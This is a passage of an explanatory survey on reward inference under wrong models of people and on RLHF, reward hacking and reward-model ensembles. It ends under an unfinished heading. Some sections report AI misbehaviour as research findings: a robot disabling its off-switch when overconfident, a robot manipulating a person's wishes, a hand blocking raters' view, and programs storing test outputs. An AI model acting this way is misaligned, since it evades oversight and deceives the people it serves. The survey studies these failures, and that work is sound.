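The damage ranges from none to a complete reversal of what the person wants, depending on the kind and size of the error. In simulations, some robots with a wrong model of the person ended up worse informed than if they had learned nothing. However, researchers have proved that under certain conditions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. One possible error is mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. People also misjudge risks, overlook options and settle for quick rewards, and a robot that doesn't allow for this will misread them. A robot also can't learn how a person goes wrong just by watching her.

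### Three explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases. Suppose Alice always walks round the vase. A robot could explain this in at least three ways:

- She wants the vase intact, and she plans well.
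- She wants the vase broken, and she always picks the action that serves her wishes worst.
- She would walk round the vase whatever she wanted.

The first explanation has reward R, the second has −R, and the third fits any reward, but all three predict the same behaviour. This differs from the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where a robot might not know whether Alice cares about the vase or likes the carpet on the longer route. The robot can settle that question by watching her in a room without a carpet, provided she plans well. But watching her in more rooms can't show whether she plans well or wants the opposite and plans perversely, because she would behave the same way in either case.

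Any reward can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour the robot saw. A robot that accepts all such pairs has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, some reward that fits will give it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one worth +1 to Alice and the other −1, without knowing which is which. The wrong choice gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 whichever action is right, and no other rule guarantees less.

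Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, does not reliably pick out the right planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that fits a person's behaviour is enough to reproduce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. A planner that ignores its reward needs only that shortest program and a line or two more, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so an Alice who wants the opposite and plans perversely is about as simple as the sensible Alice.

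They also argued that a sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such differences. They did not prove this part, and the results about program length hold only for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly.

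Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a robot needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about people that it can't get from observation. They pointed out that people must share such assumptions, since they often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has those cards. Someone who knew her could tell which by watching her at other times, but that inference would already rely on many assumptions about people.

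Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out the perverse planner. Reward learning is therefore still possible under the theorem, but its results depend on an assumption that behaviour alone cannot confirm. The practical question is how wrong that assumption can be.

### When the robot knows the bias

A bias can make a person easier to understand if the robot knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because researchers can't give a real person a chosen bias or know her true reward for certain. To create each bias, they changed one part of the standard calculation for planning in a Markov decision process (MDP), which adds an action's immediate reward to the discounted value of what is likely to follow. For instance, a short-sighted person discounts later rewards too heavily, and an optimist overrates the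 chance of good outcomes.

They tested eight such departures from perfect planning, including Boltzmann noise, on 20 small random MDPs with 64 possible rewards. The robot knew exactly how the person planned. For seven of the eight, at least one setting gave the robot a more accurate belief about the reward than watching a perfect planner did. The exception was a bias that made losses count for more than gains.

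This happens because a perfect planner often does the same thing under many different rewards. A perfect planner always takes the detour, whether it is worth one unit more to Alice than the straight route or three. A Boltzmann-rational Alice with β = 1 takes it 73 percent of the time if it is worth one unit more and 95 percent of the time if it is worth three, so the robot can infer how much she prefers the detour from how often she takes it. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks perfect behaviour carries no information about the reward and Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely. The proof assumes that the robot knows β and the exact probability of each action, which it could learn only by watching for a long time.

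In a simulated driving task, the robot had to work out which of four rewards a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars similarly under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Observing her behaviour in effect raised the robot's probability for the right reward from a quarter to about a half. Chan and colleagues suggested that people might learn to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose, but did not test this.

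All this depends on having the right model. When the robot treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its beliefs could end up worse than they started. In one example, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she didn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. The robot assumed she had considered both, so it concluded that the distant one could not be much better. Part of the damage may come from the high β, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating a person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

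The model does not have to be perfect, though. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the robot knew the person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

### Learning the bias from examples

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so researchers have tried to learn them from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A program that attributes the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

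Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, predicting what she will do given a map and a reward. In one version, the network learns from 7,000 cases in which the reward is known. The program then freezes the network and, for each new case, adjusts the reward until the predictions match her behaviour. The other version has no known rewards. Its network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, which assumes that people are close to rational, and then the program adjusts the network and the rewards together. Without that first stage, the program recovered only 2.6 percent of the available reward, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

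The tests used 14-by-14 grids and 12 simulated people. Six always took the action they thought best, and the other six had the same habits plus Boltzmann noise. Each figure is the share of the highest possible reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward.

| Model of the person | Average over all 12 | Perfect planner | Perfect planner plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
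| Network that starts out rational and adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network trained to assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Exact planning calculation, nothing learned | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was small compared with the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. This was true for the people without noise, where the exact calculation did better in all six cases. But the network trained on known rewards did better for five of the six noisy people, often by a wide margin. The exact calculation was better only when its assumptions were roughly right.

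Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, dropped the model of the person. Their network predicts a state's reward from a set of recorded behaviours. It learns to do this from many tasks with known rewards, so it doesn't need to represent why people act as they do. For every simulated person on the grids from 2019, a version of the method did at least as well as the network trained on known rewards.

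They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a particular place. The demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked when the arm always reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was consistent enough for the network to learn to reverse it.

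Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, their method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible network, perfect training, and people who behave in deployment as they did in the training data. Results can be poor with limited data, as in the pick-up task, where 80 training tasks with 100 labelled states each led to almost no progress. Where the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes learned a reward that a robot could exploit, the problem reward learning was meant to solve.

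Both approaches get around the theorem by using known rewards, which supply the information that behaviour can't. The rewards were known because the researchers had programmed the tasks and the demonstrators. An experimenter can assign a goal to real people, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but people may not pursue an assigned goal the way they pursue their own.

### Options the person never had

A robot with a correct model of how people choose can still be wrong about which options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, gave the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only pack she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy wrappers. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that one pack is worth one unit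 more to her than the other, and that it is equally likely to be either. With β = 1, her purchase raises the robot's probability that she prefers the flashy pack from 50 to 73 percent. It should have stayed at 50, because she didn't choose between the two.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on four grids with lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from her own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

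| Robot's list compared with the person's | Was the best option open to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Longer | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Longer | No | 0.23 |
| Partly different | No | 2.06 |

The first two figures cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that, when the person would make the same choice from either list, the average is zero if swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain and each arrangement is as likely as its reverse. But the proof depends on errors being equally likely in both directions, and a designer who lists every possible path will more often credit people with options they never considered than leave out options they did consider.

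The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose Alice must cross lava to reach the goal, and she takes the path with slightly less of it. The robot doesn't know about the path she rejected, but it thinks she could have taken several shorter ones with less lava. It concludes that she likes lava and long walks, when she dislikes both. The average regret of 2.06 comes mainly from a few cases like this, the largest with a regret of 24.7. The typical regret for every kind of error was zero, because the robot's mistake usually didn't change what it did.

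Freedman and colleagues suggested giving the robot a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. However, the shopper's robot also had a longer list than she did, and that kind of error did harm on average whenever the best option wasn't open to her. Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias on a fifth grid, where the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The best path never reached the goal, so she demonstrated a long one through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

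### How small does an error have to be?

The robots in these simulations often had badly wrong models of people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough. They measured the gap between two models of a person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the models' action probabilities are identical and grows as those probabilities differ more.

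They first proved that, in any task with a continuous range of actions, a person can differ from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead it to infer a badly wrong reward. The squared error in the reward's parameters exceeds half its maximum possible value. This holds even if every action in the data is the one the person was most likely to take.

The proof constructs a very odd person. Suppose Alice sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the robot sees her set it to 0.8. The robot infers that she prefers high settings. She actually prefers low ones, but is strongly attracted to a tiny range around 0.8. The range is so narrow that she rarely picks a setting in it, so the robot's model predicts her overall behaviour almost exactly. Hong and colleagues considered such a person unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to fall exactly where the data happen to be.

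Their second result rules such people out. They assumed that, as the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability follows a curve with one peak, which bends downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely, it can't become more likely again. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

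where the divergence counts only the situations the person gets into and only her true reward. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so a better model of people always brings a better guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the single-peak assumption, which fails in a simple navigation example that Hong and colleagues gave. They also assumed that enough data from a correctly modelled person would single out one reward, which sets aside the ambiguity described above. The guarantee limits the error in the reward but not the harm a robot does as a result, because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large error in behaviour.

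The limits can also be too loose to use. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the divergence that grows with the gap between her discount factor and the assumed one. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a real one of 0.8, the limit is 50. The divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among the five at random is only 1.6. The formula shows how the error shrinks as the model improves, but gives little information about its size.

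Their experiments were more encouraging. On small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model approached the simulated person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues shifted the robot's model from a near-perfect player towards the imitation, its estimate of the pad's position improved, with no sudden failures. This was their only experiment that used data from people, and it pooled all ten players into a single imitation. It also improved the model by moving it straight towards the correct one, which researchers can't do when they don't know what the correct model is.

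Researchers outside Berkeley have studied which errors IRL tolerates. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, since a reward can be only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate also found that, with enough data, a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the right course of action only if people take the best action more often than any other.

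If Alice prefers the detour and takes it 60 percent of the time, a robot that assumes β = 1 concludes that the detour is worth 0.4 units more to her than the straight route. The figure may be wrong, but the robot picks the right route. If she prefers the detour but takes the straight route 60 percent of the time out of habit, the robot infers that she prefers the straight route, and more data only makes it more certain.

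### Noticing that no reward fits

A robot may also fail because none of the rewards it considers is right. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, pointed out that tracking uncertainty does not help with this, because the robot only compares its candidate rewards with each other and never considers that all of them might be wrong. They proposed that the robot also estimate how well its candidate rewards explain what the person does, and learn less from her when they explain it badly. They tested the method on a seven-joint arm that learned from demonstrations and from pushes.

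Suppose a robot arm is carrying Alice's mug and considers only whether she wants it high or low. She pushes it sideways, away from her laptop, and the mug dips a little. A push up or down is worth +1 if it moves the mug the way she wants and −1 if it moves it the other way. The sideways push is worth +0.2 if she wants the mug low and −0.2 if she wants it high. With β = 5, the arm's belief that she wants it low rises from 50 to 88 percent. But even if she did want the mug low, the arm would have expected a sideways push less than 2 percent of the time, whereas someone choosing among the three directions at random would push sideways a third of the time. A robot that makes this comparison can conclude that her push probably had nothing to do with height and leave its belief about height almost unchanged.

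This check catches only behaviour that looks strange under every candidate reward. The shopper who buys the expensive peanuts looks like someone who enjoys a nice wrapper, so the check would not flag a problem. A robot can detect a missing feature more easily than a wrong model of how people choose.

### Deference under a wrong model

In the off-switch game, a robot lets a person stop it because her decision reveals something about what she wants, but a wrong model of her can remove that reason. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli and others, 2017) considers a robot that serves an irrational person. According to Armstrong and Mindermann's summary, such a robot should not obey her blindly, but a wrong model of her reward can also lead a robot to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

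Armstrong and Mindermann argued that if Alice often fails to get what she wants, a robot designed only to satisfy her wishes does better by taking control from her. The robot may also gain by changing what she wants. Suppose her present wishes are hard to satisfy, and she will achieve only 5 points out of a possible 100. The robot could manipulate her into wanting something easy that earns all 100, but this would lower her score on her original wishes to 4.5. The robot assigns only a 1 percent chance that the new desire would count as what she really wants. The expected score from manipulation is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4.5, or about 5.5, which is more than 5, so the robot manipulates her. As a milder example, they described an advertising system that might show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the sales that they like the product.

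A robot can also become too confident to defer. In the earlier example, an action is worth either +2 or −3 to Alice, and she uses the switch with β = 1. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and watches her steer it once, in a way that favours, by one unit, the reward under which the action is good. If it assumes β = 3, it becomes 95 percent sure that the action is good. It then expects 1.75 from acting and 1.67 from deferring, so it disables the switch. If she was steering at random, the odds are still even, so acting is worth −0.5 on average and deferring is worth 0.81.

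Alice may also judge badly because she sees only part of the situation. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad and Alice decides correctly 70 percent of the time, deferring to her is worth 0.25, which is still better than switching off. Below 60 percent, the robot does better to switch itself off. A robot that is 95 percent sure that the action is good will defer only if she is right at least 93 percent of the time. The robot therefore needs an accurate estimate of how much she can see, as well as of what she wants.

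A designer could instead make the robot defer regardless of its calculations. In the example with the switch, this rule loses 0.08 points when the robot's confidence is justified and gains 1.31 when the odds are really even. The rule is worth having if there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the robot's confidence comes from a wrong model.

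## Did language-model training take these ideas over, or reach them separately?

Language-model developers mostly reached the shared mathematics separately, through older work on learning from comparisons. Their standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model against a reward that a neural network has learned from people's judgements. RLHF uses the same choice formula as the Berkeley papers, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, three years before Jeon and colleagues described their general version. Berkeley influenced how some of those researchers described the problem more than it influenced the method they built.

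### From written examples to a trained assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, into a model that follows instructions. They called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the training had three steps:

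1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned to score answers so that the better-ranked ones came out higher.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

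The example answers from the first step train the language model directly. They are hardly used as evidence about the reward, although Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that these answers averaged zero. In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the example answers and the comparisons would both update a single belief about the reward.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

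In the third step the language model may drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − κ · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the model from the first step. The number κ (kappa) sets the strength of the penalty. The papers use β for this number, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. The model that maximises this on average gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/κ). Suppose the starting model gives an odd answer 1 percent of the time and an ordinary one 99 percent, and the reward model overrates the odd one by 3 units. The trained model then gives the odd answer 17 percent of the time if κ = 1, and more than 99 percent of the time if κ = 0.3.

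*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) says the penalty is partly meant to keep the model within the range where the reward model is valid. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

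### The same formula, with two options

To fit the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and minimised the average of

−ln σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

over all the pairs in which a contractor put A above B. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ by exp(r(A)) turns it into the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β = 1. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the rewards that make the contractors' choices most probable. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the options are the two answers and each answer stands for itself. The reward gap is also the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained their reward model to predict exactly that quantity. If people choose A three times out of four, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

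Statisticians have used this form since Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, and the Elo rating system in chess uses it to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cites both, along with the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology.

The two-option case is also the easiest to compute. Inverse reward design (IRD) needs a plan for every alternative proxy, while a comparison needs only two passes through the reward model. Developers run the compute-heavy reinforcement learning after fitting the reward, so they don't have to repeat it for every candidate reward. This probably explains much of why developers adopted comparisons for large models but not IRD.

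### Who had it first

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and fitted a reward to their choices while the agent trained. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips. They presented this as scaling up earlier research on learning from preferences, including a 2012 method by Wilson and others that used Bayesian inference to learn from comparisons of trajectories. They also wrote that their work could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley game of 2016, with a human who can act only by stating preferences. But their algorithm doesn't solve that game, because it doesn't model the person as a teacher and its agent simply maximises the current estimate of the reward.

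Berkeley's influence is clearest in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research proposal from DeepMind. The proposal credits the cooperative game with two insights that also motivated its plan: an agent can usefully optimise a reward it can't observe, and a main difficulty is finding efficient ways for people to communicate their intentions. It also criticises the game for replacing the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior over rewards. The game also assumes that the user can observe her own reward, in which case she could write it down.

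Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, traced the language-model branch of RLHF to this proposal. Ouyang and colleagues took from it their aim of training models to act in accordance with users' intentions, so some Berkeley thinking may have reached InstructGPT indirectly. However, Ouyang and colleagues didn't cite the cooperative game, IRD, or the paper by Jeon and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues cited neither the cooperative game nor IRD, and in 2019 they were already asking people to pick the best of four answers and fitting a four-option Boltzmann formula. A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers hadn't read a paper, but the dates rule out Jeon and colleagues' 2020 formalism as the source of this method. Lambert and colleagues noticed that the RLHF literature seldom mentions even inverse reinforcement learning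 (IRL), a closely related problem, and attributed this mainly to the engineering path by which a stable method emerged.

Ideas also travelled towards Berkeley. Jeon and colleagues cited Christiano's work as one of the methods their formula covers, and thanked him for comments on their manuscript. Berkeley also had its own research on comparisons, including papers Dragan co-wrote in 2016 and 2017 on choosing which trajectories to ask people to compare.

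Four Berkeley researchers, including Dragan and Freedman, later helped write a survey of RLHF's weaknesses, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), as did Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT. The survey separates problems that better practice could fix from those that would need a different method. It counts careless mistakes by raters among the fixable ones. In one experiment it cites, people judged from flat images whether a robot hand was grasping an object, and the robot learned to put its hand in their line of sight instead of grasping the object. The survey lists people's inability to judge difficult work well, and a model's ability to mislead them, as fundamental limits. People checking summaries written by a language model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

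### What the standard method leaves out

Jeon and colleagues noted that much work on reward learning looks only for the most probable reward and doesn't compute a posterior. InstructGPT's reward model is an example. If contractors never compared an answer that invents a source with one that doesn't, the reward model still gives both a definite score, much as Alice's terrain detector gave a label to lava. Christiano and colleagues had gone a little further by training several reward predictors and asking people about the clips on which they disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than asking about clips chosen at random.

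The standard loss also has no term for how reliable each rater is. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If the contractors all wanted the same thing and every pair was equally hard to judge, this rate would mean that each picked the better answer about 84 percent of the time. But the same rate would arise if nobody made mistakes and 16 percent of the contractors always preferred the opposite answer. The loss is the same in both cases, so the model learns to favor the majority's choice either way.

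Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random. For two clips ten units apart in reward, the formula without this assumption predicts almost no wrong answers, while theirs predicts about one in 20. One careless click therefore has much less effect on the learned reward.

A comparison also depends on which answers the rater saw. If every answer on offer was polite, the choices give no evidence of how much people mind rudeness. An IRD robot would therefore remain unsure about rudeness, but a fitted reward model has no record of what its raters never saw. Limited comparisons can cause bad behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

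Developers respond by collecting more comparisons as the model changes, which Bai and colleagues did about once a week. This corrects the reward after the model's behavior has exposed a fault in it, while IRD tries to make the robot cautious beforehand. The penalty κ does provide some caution in advance, because it gives the model something familiar to fall back on, as the reference point does in worst-case planning. But the penalty doesn't grow where the reward is less certain.

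The method also has no step for asking users what they want. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the user wanted from the prompt and to skip prompts that were very unclear. They acknowledged that a contractor's guess could differ from what the user meant.

The contractors, too, could respond only by giving ratings. During one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told the contractors to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The contractors could see this but could only keep rating, and the researchers were asleep until the run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every rater a way to stop the training.

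### The return of the written reward

Before RLHF, researchers who applied reinforcement learning to language often used rewards that a program could calculate, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which measure how much a text overlaps with a human-written reference. Ziegler and colleagues considered such rewards poor proxies for what people want, and learned a reward from human choices instead. Casper and colleagues credited RLHF with reducing reward hacking compared with hand-specified proxies. But RLHF didn't eliminate it. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because raters could check copied text quickly.

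Developers now also train language models on rewards that people specify directly. A coding task comes with automated tests, and a mathematics problem with an answer that a program can check. For work that no program can check, such as an essay, developers may write a rubric (a list of points to look for) and have another language model grade the answer against it. Unlike a human rater, a test gives the same result every time, and a confident tone doesn't affect it. Casper and colleagues warned that models trained by RLHF can win approval by sounding sure when they are wrong.

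But a test suite is a proxy reward in the sense of IRD. Suppose Alice wants a program that sorts any list, and she writes three tests. A real sorting program passes them, and so does a program that just stores the three expected outputs. Alice had only honest attempts at sorting in mind, and the tests work well for those. If the language model's honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time and the stored answers always pass, the average rewards are 0.4 and 1, so reinforcement learning favours the stored answers.

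IRD would treat her tests as evidence from that setting. She would have written the same three tests whether or not she minded stored answers, so they don't show which is true. Suppose one candidate reward gives 1 to any program that passes, and the other gives 1 only to a program that really sorts. A working sorting program gets 1 under both, while the stored answers get 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so a worst-case planner writes the sorting program.

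A rubric has the same form as the weighted sums in the Berkeley papers. If a rubric for a letter of complaint gives 3 points for stating the problem, 2 for asking for a refund and 1 for politeness, a letter with an invented order number loses no points, because invention has a weight of zero, like the vase that Alice forgot to mention. The grading model can also misjudge whether the letter meets each point, and a letter can be worded to get a favourable judgement. Better grading would fix that error, but the rubric would still have no item for invented details.

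Using IRD here would require information that test suites and rubrics don't contain, most importantly which attempts the writer had in mind when writing them. It could also require a separate training run for each alternative set of tests.

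## Does uncertainty about the reward curb reward hacking in language models?

In experiments, tracking uncertainty about the reward reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. The most common method is to train several reward models and distrust an answer when they disagree about it. This fails when the models all make the same mistake, which often happens because researchers usually build them in similar ways. An alternative is to limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, without considering uncertainty about the reward.

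### Over-optimisation

When a developer trains a language model against a fixed reward model, the answers usually improve for a while and then get worse, even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In an extreme case from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) asked a model, after long training, for an example of a company that gives back to the community. Its answer soon became repetitive, with long runs of "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance". The answer scored 7.1 on the reward model used in training and −0.9 on a larger, better one.

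Measuring the effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

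They measured how far each method had moved the model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. The gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 37 percent of the distance at which it returns to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit new results up to n = 60,000.

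Larger proxies and more training labels gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training and reached its peak at almost the same distance.

Random error explains part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus an independent error that varies just as much. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then only 2 points better than average, because choosing high scores also selects lucky errors. But in this simple model, true quality would rise more slowly than the score and never fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that there must be another cause. One candidate is the problem Alice had with lava, since training moves the language model towards kinds of text that the reward model never learned to judge.

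### Several reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models on the same data. The models in a group, or ensemble, differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order in which they saw the data. Coste and colleagues combined the scores R₁ to R_k of an answer in three ways:

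- the mean of the scores,
- the worst case, min Rᵢ,
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models give answer A the scores 5, 5 and 1, and answer B the scores 3, 3 and 3.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | 3 |
| Worst case | 1 | 3 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.89 | 3 |

A ranks higher by mean score, and B ranks higher by worst case. With the variance penalty, B ranks higher whenever λ is above 0.19. The cautious choice, B, is right if A is a bad answer that two of the models overrate, but it gives up a better answer if A is unusually good and one model misjudges it.

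The worst-case rule has the same form as worst-case planning in Lavaland, with reward models in place of sampled weights and answers in place of routes. It also has the same problem with constants. A reward model learns only from the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt, so adding any constant to all its scores for that prompt fits the data equally well. If the third model adds 10, A scores 5, 5 and 11 while B scores 3, 3 and 13. Every model ranks the answers as before, but the worst-case rule now selects A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The penalty serves the same purpose as the reference point in inverse reward design (IRD).

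The two methods differ in where the disagreement comes from. In IRD, the weight on lava can take any value the prior allows, so the sampled rewards will disagree about lava. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network and are trained on the same comparisons disagree about unfamiliar text only if their random seeds happen to make them.

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate the rate at which human raters disagree. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher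 with noisy ones. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation. The mean rule did show it when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can pull the average up.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues removed the rest by adding the usual KL penalty at κ = 0.01, with almost no loss in final quality. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as strong (κ = 0.2), and the final quality was clearly lower. The ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were almost as large as the language model, so they did more than make up for a small reward model.

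### When every reward model makes the same mistake

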